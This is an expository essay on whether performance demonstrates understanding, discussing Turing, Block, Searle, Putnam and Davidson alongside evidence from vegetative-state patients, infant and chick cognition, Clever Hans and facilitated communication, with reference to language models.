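People's answers can also depend on what they have just heard. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Some watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the rest watched nothing. Everyone then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having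 intentions, remembering things and understanding how others are feeling. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings, but they did affect other attitudes, such as trust. The researchers found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

Stone also tried to influence people with news stories that described language models either in human terms or as computation, but found no effect. News stories may have less influence than videos, or the companion video may have worked because it described models as having intentions, not just as resembling people. Even so, a few minutes of narration raised the ratings in two experiments, although the language models were the same whichever video people watched.

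## Thought experiments that separate performance from understanding

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. He thought it would be absurd to settle the question by taking a poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

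Philosophers have since imagined several cases that seem to separate performance from thought, and these cases do not all challenge the same claim. Ned Block and John Searle describe systems that seem to understand but do not. Hilary Putnam describes people who never show what they feel, and Donald Davidson describes a creature that has never learned anything.

### An examination on a sonnet

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if this means we must feel a machine's thoughts to be sure it has any, the same is true of other people. In practice, he wrote, we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

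Turing points out that examiners already use oral examinations to discover whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning the writer of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who reminds the writer of Christmas, wouldn't mind the comparison. The writer replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

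Someone who had only memorised the sonnet could not have answered like this, because each question depends on the previous reply, and the writer has to deal with metre, what a phrase suggests, and an exception. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance".

Turing treated passing his test as sufficient grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but he did not say that understanding consists in passing. He allowed that a machine might think so differently from us that it would fail, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether machines can pass is not the same as asking whether they think, but is near enough for his purposes. This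 makes it hard to read him as offering a definition, although many philosophers have.

The strength of the evidence from a conversation depends on the examiner. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, so a short, friendly chat is much weaker evidence than Turing's examination. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, but the models' performance on longer and harder tasks matters more.

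### A list of every conversation

Turing thought a good examiner would see through a machine that merely played back a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Block imagined a recording that would pass any hour-long examination. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed woman keeps her capacity to answer even though she can't use it. The view he opposed is therefore close to an ability-based account.

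Block imagines a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour but that, he says, "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. The machine could even seem to learn, since the list includes conversations in which the judge explains a new word and the machine later uses it correctly.

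Block's example counts against the claim that being able to display thinking is enough to make something a thinker, but not against the claim that a thinker must have this ability. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it processes information, though he admits that he can't say much about what this is. His objection doesn't depend on the machine's lack of schooling, since he says that a machine of the same kind assembled by a cosmic accident would be just as stupid. He also doesn't require a machine to work as we do, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

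In a simpler example from Block, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but he is only copying each one's moves to the other board. An ability-based account easily explains this case, because Jones could not keep up his play if either grandmaster left. Block's machine works without help once the programmers have finished, so it is a more serious counterexample.

The list would be enormous. Take a conversation of just 300 words, or about two minutes of talk, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000. Each word could be any of the 20,000, so the number of possible strings is

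20,000³⁰⁰ = 2³⁰⁰ × 10¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹²⁹⁰

Block's machine needs only the strings in which one party is sensible, but the other party may type anything, including gibberish. If the judge types half the words, a machine that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say must still have replies for 20,000¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁴⁵, different inputs. By comparison, McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

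Nobody could build Block's machine, but he replies that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The reply is fair. We could refute the claim that winning a football match consists in having the louder crowd by describing a team with quieter supporters that scores more goals, even if no such match had ever taken place. An ability-based account also says what understanding consists in, so its defenders can't dismiss the machine merely because it would be too big to fit in the universe.

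They can, however, question how far to trust our judgement of it. We know what winning a football match is before we hear about the quiet supporters. But when we think of Block's machine, we probably picture a clerk at a filing cabinet, and a cabinet with 10⁶⁴⁵ drawers is unlike anything whose abilities we have ever had to judge.

If performance is only evidence of understanding, the size of Block's list is a reason to rely on that evidence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, take Turing to claim only that a machine that does well in the real world thinks. No real machine can store a reply to every possible conversation, so one that can handle whatever a probing examiner asks must be doing something other than looking up replies. This doesn't prove that it understands, but it rules out Block's explanation of its success. That explanation also fails for language models,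 which are not stored lists. Block suggests that a smaller list combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. McDermott objects that no one has come close to building such a program, and that making the list much smaller would mean solving hard problems about language and knowledge.

McDermott also disputes Block's verdict on the machine. Suppose a program accurately modelled the mind of a woman, Aunt Bertha, and we agreed that it had thoughts. It could pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so a second program could work out everything it would do in every possible hour and store the results in a table. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, and concludes that anyone who grants thoughts to the program should grant them to the table too. The argument undermines the idea that the machine's replies must come from human programmers,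 since no programmer thought of them. But one can still say that all the thinking took place while the second program was filling in the table, and that looking up the results is not more thinking.

A stronger defence of the ability-based account is that the machine can't continue the conversation beyond an hour. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. But he concedes that if we set aside death, boredom and limited memory, people probably have an unlimited capacity for conversation, which his machine lacks. He thinks this concession is harmless because a behaviourist could not describe the unlimited capacity without mentioning mental mechanisms. But an ability-based account doesn't have to be behaviourist, and Kenny's distinction between an ability and its vehicle allows for mechanisms. Its defenders can therefore say that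 the machine and Aunt Bertha have different abilities, even if no one-hour test could tell them apart. Similarly, Wittgenstein's pupil had a different ability from his teacher before he reached 1000.

Block can respond by imagining a tape that grows forever as programmers add to it, or one that grows by itself. This removes the time limit but makes it even less clear what we should say about the machine.

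### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, also denies that displaying understanding is enough for having it, but his argument covers all computer programs, not just lists. He was responding to work such as Roger Schank's at Yale. Schank's programs answered questions about short stories using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't say so.

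Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands out answers. He gets so good at this that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he says he still doesn't understand a word of the stories. Since he does everything a computer would do if the rules were its program, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

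If Searle is right, his argument also counts against some model-based accounts, because he could follow the right internal procedures with as little understanding as the wrong ones. Block doesn't go this far, since he thinks some systems made of people following rules for symbols would be intelligent, provided the causes and effects of their inner states were organised like ours.

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not understand Chinese, so nothing in the system could.

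This inference is faulty, because what is true of a man, such as his weight, needn't be true of everything inside him. Searle's better point is that the supposed Chinese part of him doesn't know that one of its symbols refers to hamburgers. It knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But defenders of the systems reply would dispute this description. Searle complains that their only reason for believing in a second mind inside him is that it passes the Turing test, which is the test in dispute. The complaint is fair, but his own argument assumes that if he isn't aware of any understanding, there is none.

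A defender of the ability-based account can agree with Searle that he wouldn't understand Chinese, even if he had memorised everything and were walking around Beijing. He couldn't order lunch from a menu or say in English what a story was about. If someone shouted in Chinese that the building was on fire, he might give an excellent reply but stay where he was. Ryle expected someone who knows how to tie a knot to use that knowledge in several different ways, but Searle could use what he had memorised in only one. His case is therefore no objection to an account that requires a wide range of abilities.

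In the robot reply, the system gains the missing abilities because the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, so the robot can find the hamburger and leave the burning building. Searle puts himself in the computer's place again. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and still understands only the rules.

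This shows that the man inside the robot doesn't understand Chinese, but nobody had claimed that he did. Asking whether the robot understands it raises the systems reply again, and Searle's answer to that reply is less convincing here because the robot can do much more than the man can. Searle admits that if a robot behaved like us over a wide range of situations, we would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind. He thinks we would change our view if we learned that a man shuffling symbols was producing its behaviour. Searle therefore treats performance as good evidence of a mind until we learn how it was produced.

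He makes the same distinction in reply to the objection that we know other people understand only from their behavior. He says he is asking what he attributes to people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He also accepts that a machine can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. He thinks understanding depends on what the brain's physical makeup causes, and that another material might have the same effects. But he doesn't explain which features of the brain matter, so we can't use his account to check whether a machine has them.

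### People who never show pain

Block and Searle question whether performance is sufficient, while Putnam (1965) questions whether it is necessary. In *Brains and Behavior*, an attack on behaviourism, he imagines a community of "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every wince, scream and clenched fist. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but mention it only in pleasant, well-modulated voices.

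Perhaps we can attribute pain to these people only because their children still cry. Putnam therefore supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born already speaking the language, sharing their parents' beliefs about pain, and knowing the multiplication table. Eventually these people become "super-super-spartans", who don't talk about pain and pretend not to know what the word means. Putnam says they still have pains and know that they do.

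He argues that pain normally causes certain behaviour, and that causes are distinct from their effects. He compares pain to polio. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. A person could also have the disease without the textbook symptoms.

The example refutes the claim that people must already have shown a mental state to have it. Putnam adds a case in which one super-spartan abandons the community's ideals, starts to wince and groan, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. It would be absurd to say that the others felt pain only because this one man showed his.

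The example is a weaker objection to the claim that understanding must be demonstrable in principle. A super-spartan who understands long division but is determined never to do any could still do it, and would if she changed her mind. Block makes the same point about an intelligent person who perfectly feigns stupidity but can still answer sensibly. An ability-based account can therefore accept all of Putnam's cases and apply them to understanding, because a person can have an ability without using it.

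Pain is easier to fake than understanding. An actor who isn't in pain can groan convincingly, but a boy who can't do long division can't fool a competent examiner for long, because he would have to keep doing the divisions correctly, and then he would be able to do long division. Block notes that for this reason the usual example of the perfect actor doesn't show that intelligence takes more than performance, and that he needed a machine instead.

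Putnam allows that his super-super-spartans' pains can be detected. He supposes that scientists discover waves from human brains that they can decode into unspoken thoughts, and that the same method works on these people. The evidence would be indirect, but so is our evidence from sunlight that there is cadmium in the sun. This is awkward for Dummett, who wanted understanding to show in the use of language, because the waves would reveal what a person was thinking even if that person never used any words.

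Putnam assumes that the babies in his thought experiment know the multiplication table at birth. He does not ask whether they can know it without ever having had a lesson.

### Swampman

In his 1987 paper *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body as he stands in a swamp. By coincidence, it also turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, goes to his house and appears to write philosophy, and no one can tell it from Davidson.

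Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and couldn't mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he had never learned the word from any dealings with houses. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could be said to have any thoughts at all. He used the example to support the claim that thinking must have been learned, or at least must have the right history. Many people instead find it obvious that Swampman thinks, and take him to be a counterexample to any history requirement.

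Davidson is clearly right about some of this. Words like "remember" and "recognise" refer to the past, so Swampman can't remember a wedding he never attended, however vividly he describes it. The same may apply to thoughts about particular people. Most of us would hesitate to say that he understands Davidson's wife. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' imagined therapist seemed to understand Alex but not Alex's double, whom it had never met.

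It is much less clear that he fails to understand long division. If we ask him to divide 952 by 7, he answers 136, explains each step, and finds the mistake when we show him a faulty version. Long division doesn't require past contact with any particular person or place. To deny that he understands it, we would have to say that someone can do, explain and check divisions as well as any teacher and still lack understanding because of where his body came from. Anyone who thinks understanding depends on history also has to say when the deficiency ends. After living in a house for a month, Swampman would presumably begin to mean something by "house", even though he could do nothing with the word that he couldn't do on his first day.

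But Swampman is also a problem for the ability-based account. Its best answer to Kripke was that a person counts as adding 2, rather than following some odder rule, because of the practice in which he learned to add. Swampman never learned to add. One reply is that he joins the practice as soon as he takes part in it, for example by accepting a shopkeeper's correction when he miscounts his change. His readiness to accept correction would then make him count as adding, as we usually think a person's schooling does. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether he was adding if he worked through some sums while still alone in the swamp.

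Block and Davidson thus disagree about whether an accidental origin matters to thought. For Block, the way the machine works is why it fails, whether a cosmic accident or programmers produced it. Davidson's replica works exactly as Davidson did, but he denied that it thought. Anyone who accepts both verdicts needs two separate requirements, one about inner workings and one about history, and neither example supports the other.

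### Two people listening to the news

Jefferson's complaint that a machine would feel nothing has a more careful modern version. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson described two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French, and Jack speaks only English. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences seem very different, and the obvious explanation is that Jacques has an experience of understanding. If that experience is part of understanding, a system that felt nothing could not understand French, however well it answered questions about the broadcast.

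A defender of the ability-based account can accept that Jacques's experience is different but deny that this difference is his understanding. Jacques still understands French when he is asleep and not having that experience. After listening to the news, he can say what happened, notice when the newsreader contradicts herself, and decide to take an umbrella because of the forecast. If he could do none of this, we would not say that he had understood, however meaningful the words had seemed to him.

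This answer counts against the idea that understanding is a particular experience. It is compatible with the weaker claim that only a being *capable* of such experiences can understand, since Jacques doesn't lose that capability when he falls asleep. Chen and colleagues note that earlier philosophers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but some recent writers think the conscious experience of imagining is essential to it. In their example, someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth then sees the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn, and seems to gain a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind.

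She also gains the ability to judge roughly how many Earths would fit side by side across the Sun (about 109, the cube root of 1,300,000) without calculating it. A machine could get the same answer by arithmetic. If we think she still understands something the machine doesn't, we are counting the experience itself as understanding, and no list of abilities will change our minds. But we would then need a reason to call the experience extra understanding rather than just a vivid way of acquiring understanding.

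### Passing every possible test

The examples of Searle, Jones and the super-spartans show that actual performance is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. It is much harder to refute the claim that a system understands a subject if it could pass every possible test of it, with no limit on the length of the test or the kind of response. Searle, with his memorised Chinese, would fail such a test if he had to use a menu, and Block's ordinary list would fail if the test lasted more than an hour.

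Block suggests some machines that would last longer. One computes the movements of every elementary particle in your body to work out what you would type in response to any question. Another does the same with your neurons, and a third uses a complete theory of your psychology. None of them needs a gigantic list, and each could continue for years by solving the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks that when such a machine produced your philosophical remarks, it would only be calculating what you would say, not doing philosophy.

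He describes these machines as "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete. The verdict is far less convincing here than it was for the list. A machine that simulated your neurons could find the error in a division no one had done before, and it would do so by going through a sequence of states that matched your brain's. Someone who already believes that simulated thinking isn't thinking won't be persuaded otherwise, but the example gives other people little reason to agree with them. Swampman doesn't help either, because those who deny that he understands are relying on a view about history that the example was supposed to support.

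These examples therefore don't refute the claim about every possible test, though none of them proves it. No examiner can apply the claim directly, because an examiner sees a limited number of answers, which always fit more than one rule, and has to infer what the system would do in all the other cases. Even if understanding is nothing more than ability, facts about how the system produced its answers and how it acquired the ability to produce them can strengthen or weaken that inference.

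## Infants, animals and patients in whom ability, teaching and display come apart

Some real people and animals raise questions similar to those raised by the imaginary super-spartans and Swampman. Doctors treat patients who may understand what they hear but can't move. Psychologists study babies and newly hatched chicks that nobody has taught anything, and they have tested a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on cognitive science, presents the methods developed for such cases as tools for judging AI systems.

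### Following commands without moving

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues described a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which a patient is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. They placed her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood, and asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time, with rests in between. At other times they asked her to imagine walking around her house. The tennis instruction activated a region involved in imagining coordinated movements, and the house instruction activated other regions, including one used for navigation. The researchers could not distinguish her results statistically from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

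Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest, and occurred in the regions people use for the imagery. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity in those regions. The timing is better evidence than this scan of a single volunteer, because activity that continues for half a minute and stops on cue is hard to explain unless the woman understood what to do.

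*Consensus on covert awareness*, a study of expert opinion, describes a later experiment in which five of 54 patients succeeded at the imagery tasks. Two of the five had a diagnosis of vegetative state. One patient used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres. At the bedside, 241 of them did not visibly respond to commands. When researchers gave these patients tasks such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, 60 (25%) responded on functional MRI or on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Some of the 241 appeared conscious because they could follow a moving object with their eyes, and these patients made up about half of the 60. The proportion who responded varied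 from 2% to 45% between centres, so we can't assume that it is 25% among unresponsive patients in general.

The tests also miss many people who understand. Of the 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on the scan or EEG. Bodien and colleagues think this is partly because the tests require several minutes of sustained attention and memory, whereas a patient can squeeze a hand in a moment. Even some healthy volunteers fail the tests.

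EEG tests can also produce false positives. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, applied ten published methods of analysis to EEG recordings of hospital patients who had received no command. Seven methods produced false positives in 7% of patients or fewer, and the other three in 14% to 23%. With one of those three, repeating the test raised the share of patients who appeared to respond at least once from 14% after one run to 63% after seven. After the researchers corrected a statistical error in another of the three, its false-positive rate fell below 1% in new patients, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients really were imagining movements. These results don't affect Owen's finding, which came from a brain scanner rather than EEG, but they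 make Bodien and colleagues' count of 60 patients less certain, because some of those patients responded only on EEG. They don't show how many of the 60 were false positives.

Her case refutes the claim that anyone who understands must show it in ordinary behaviour, but not the claim that understanding must be demonstrable in principle, because the scan was itself a demonstration. She did what the researchers asked when they asked, and they could tell that she had. This is more like raising a hand than having a blood test. A patient who answers questions by imagining tennis is using language, which is what Dummett required. Putnam's decoded brain waves were different, because they would reveal a super-spartan's thoughts without any cooperation.

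Some newer methods are more like Putnam's waves. *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* describes two teenage boys with severe brain injuries who listened to a story while their EEG showed signs that their brains were processing its sounds and meaning. The method helps with patients who can't concentrate long enough to follow a command, but its results are weaker evidence of understanding because the boys didn't have to do anything with what they heard.

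Other patients may be moving in ways too slight for doctors to notice. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients*, filmed comatose patients while playing them recorded commands to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. A program that tracked individual pores on their faces detected eye movements after the command in 30 of 36 patients, while doctors saw eye-opening in 25. On average, the program detected the movements about four days earlier. Opening the eyes at the sound of a voice might show only that someone is waking up, so the researchers trained a second program to identify the command from the patient's movements. They found that eye-opening was 81% specific to the command to open the eyes.

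These studies also show that "in principle" can't mean "with the instruments we have now". If it did, patients like Owen's would not have understood speech until someone thought of asking them to imagine playing tennis.

### What babies expect of objects

The patients had learned their language before they were injured, so their cases can't show whether understanding has to be learned. Infants provide better evidence. Since they can't follow instructions, researchers usually measure how long they look at things. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment in which infants aged two and a half months watched a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the screen lifted, the ball was either resting against the near side of the wall or on the far side, as though it had passed through. The infants looked longer when the ball was on the far side, which suggests that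 they expected the wall to stop it.

But babies also look longer at things simply because they are new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two explanations in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, which combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. In each study, the infants watched one event repeatedly, then saw an expected event and a surprising one, such as a ball that stayed up without support. They looked about 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the last showing of the familiar one, presumably because it looked different. They looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the surprising event than at the expected one.

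Different factors predicted the effects of surprise and visual novelty. Infants who had grown more bored with the first event responded more strongly to visual novelty, but not to surprise. Only the effect of surprise was smaller in studies of older infants. These differences are good evidence that infants respond to something besides how an event looks. Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence that journals had favoured studies with positive results, so the true effect of surprise may be smaller than reported.

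Whether infants understand number is more controversial. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed 5-month-olds a Mickey Mouse doll, hid it with a screen, and let them see a second doll go behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. Other infants, who saw two dolls and then a hand take one away, looked longer if there were still two. Wynn concluded that humans are born able to do simple arithmetic.

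*Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined later attempts to repeat Wynn's experiment, covering 550 infants in 26 samples. On average, the infants looked longer at the wrong answer, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers thought some publication bias was likely, but not enough to explain the whole effect. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) is more sceptical, pointing out that Wynn's original results only just reached statistical significance and that publication bias inflates averages like this one.

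Even if the effect is real, the infants may not be doing arithmetic. Infants who saw one doll join another looked longer at one doll, which they had also seen before the screen went up. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, investigated whether infants simply prefer a familiar sight. This can't be the full explanation, because Wynn found that infants also looked longer at three dolls than at two after seeing one added to another. A better explanation is that infants track particular objects without counting them. Christodoulou and colleagues describe an experiment in which the screen was already up when the two dolls arrived, one after the other, and the infants no longer looked longer at the wrong number. It is unclear why the timing of the screen would matter if they had been adding.

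Infants are less likely to be tracking each object separately when the groups are large. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke's *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (2000) found that 6-month-olds could distinguish 8 items from 16, but not 8 from 12. Smyth and Ansari's *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?* (2020) concluded that the published studies contain evidence that infants can tell numbers apart, though the evidence is weaker for large numbers than for small ones. A baby with this ability has some sense of quantity, but understands far less about numbers than the girl who learned to count on the stairs.

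Averages of small studies also call for caution. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that 7-month-olds could learn an abstract pattern of syllables, such as "ga ti ti", and notice when new syllables broke it. A later meta-analysis of 91 studies found an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Thirty laboratories then tested the claim together, following a plan they had registered in advance. In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) report that the 650 infants in the main analysis showed no sign of having learned the pattern, and that the data strongly favoured no effect. That experiment wasn't about objects or number, but the average effect in the earlier meta-analysis was nearly as large as those found by Kunin and by Christodoulou and their colleagues. A joint experiment on Wynn's dolls would therefore be more informative than another average of the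 existing studies.

Researchers have also measured infants' pupils for signs of surprise. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, found no clear response to impossible events in 9- to 10-month-olds, including events involving number and solid objects. They tested only 21 infants, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

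### Chicks without experience

By the age of two and a half months, a baby has spent weeks watching objects bump into one another, and might have learned from this, without being taught, that they are solid. Researchers cannot test this by keeping a baby from seeing objects, but they can control almost everything a chick sees after it hatches. Chicks also become attached to the first conspicuous object they see moving, and try to rejoin it when it disappears.

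In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared each chick alone with a small object and let it get used to following the object behind screens. In the test, the object vanished and the chick had to choose between two screens. One could have hidden the object, but the other could not because it was, for example, too low or too narrow. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have hidden the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck it.

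For *Arithmetic in newborn chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani and colleagues reared chicks with five identical objects. Within days of hatching, the chicks watched the objects disappear behind two screens. In some tests, the researchers then moved objects from one screen to the other in full view. The chicks tended to go to the screen that now hid more objects, even when it had hidden fewer at first.

The chicks had seen objects go behind screens before the tests, but no one had taught them which screens could hide which objects or rewarded them for choosing the larger group. They were also raised without most of the ordinary experience that might have taught a baby the same things.

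### Reflex, perception or thought

On Derek Melser's theory, these abilities can't count as thinking, because nobody taught them. He could call them reflexes, which is what he called the abilities a baby needs to copy a smile.

When a chick makes its choice, it can see two screens but not the object, so it has to use what it saw earlier to decide where to go. "Reflex" is a poor description of this, because a reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, like blinking at a puff of air. Infants also do more than stare. In an experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, described in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, 11-month-olds saw an object do something impossible and could then play with it. They explored it more than infants who had seen it behave normally, and were more likely to learn something new about it. Infants tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall,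 and to drop one that had seemed to float.

A more serious reply is that all this is perception. When a cat walks behind a fence, we see a single cat rather than a row of slices, without having to reason. The visual system may also track objects that are out of sight, so an infant can be surprised by the ball beyond the wall without having thought about walls. This may well be right about the youngest infants, but it doesn't help Melser, because he counts perceiving as thinking. Someone who distinguishes perceiving from thinking can accept that perceptual expectations are innate and still say that thinking has to be learned.

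The experiments on banging and dropping make that distinction harder to draw, since the infants seem to use what they perceived to decide what to try next. But an 11-month-old who bangs a toy on the table has at most a little of one ability on Hills's list, the ability to deal with similar cases. The infants and chicks therefore cast doubt on whether every ability we might call thinking has to be taught, though they give us no reason to expect that anyone could understand long division without having learned it.

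### A horse that had been to school

The chicks had abilities without any teaching, but in the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to have learned his from lessons. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, had spent years giving him lessons in arithmetic, reading and other subjects. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and got sums right even when strangers asked the questions and von Osten was away. In 1904, a commission of experts watched him and found no sign of trickery.

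The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which no one present did. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans answered 3 of 31 such questions correctly, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew both numbers. He also did badly when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

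Pfungst discovered that people leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and that this started Hans tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. They were unaware of both movements. Pfungst later took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping out answers with his hand while people thought of numbers, and nearly all of them gave him the same signal.

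Hans had an impressive ability to respond to movements that scientists had missed while watching him closely, but this wasn't the ability to add. He could give the right answer only if somebody nearby already knew it, whereas someone who can add doesn't need anyone nearby to know it. An ability-based account explains this case as easily as it explains Block's example of Jones and the two chess grandmasters.

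Hans's education shows why knowing how a pupil was taught may not settle what the pupil understands. Von Osten taught him arithmetic patiently and in the open, doing the sums with him and correcting his mistakes. From these lessons Hans learned to watch people's heads rather than to do arithmetic. Knowing what a teacher meant to teach therefore doesn't tell us what the pupil learned, even when the pupil performs very well.

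### Whose words are they?

Facilitated communication became popular around 1990 as a way to help people with severe autism and other disabilities who could not speak. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while the person types. Many people who had never seemed to understand much language began to produce fluent sentences, and some wrote poetry. Supporters argued that these people had understood all along but couldn't control their movements well enough to show it.

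We now know that some brain-injured patients are in that position, so the idea wasn't absurd. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested it in 1993 with 12 people with autism and 9 facilitators. They paired each person with a facilitator and showed both a picture of an everyday object, sometimes the same and sometimes different. Neither could see the other's picture. The researchers then asked the person with autism to type the name of the object in their own picture. Nobody typed the correct name unless the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, they sometimes typed the name of the object that only the facilitator had seen.

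Other blinded tests had similar results. Bronwyn Hemsley and colleagues reviewed the research in 2018 and found no evidence that the messages came from the people with disabilities. Most facilitators, like the people who questioned Hans, seem not to have realised that the answers were their own.

These tests show that the typing was not evidence of understanding, because the same words would have appeared whatever the person with autism had seen or thought. Some of the 12 people may still have understood a good deal more than they could express. A test of hidden understanding is convincing only if it gives a negative result when there is nothing to find, so it matters that Owen's patient was alone in the scanner, and Gorenshtein and colleagues were right to try the EEG methods on people who had heard no command.

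### Teaching people to think

Von Osten hoped to teach a horse to reason, and many schools hope to teach students reasoning as a separate subject. Williams (2018), in *Thinking Beyond Rationalism*, describes an English school-leaving qualification in "Thinking Skills" that aimed to develop intellectual skills "independent of subject content". The philosopher Harvey Siegel defends a similar idea, holding that a critical thinker is someone who is appropriately moved by reasons, and that the logical principles we use to assess reasons are the same in every subject. Gerald Smith argues that a thinking skill is a mental procedure with steps that people can put in order, and that such procedures transfer between subjects.

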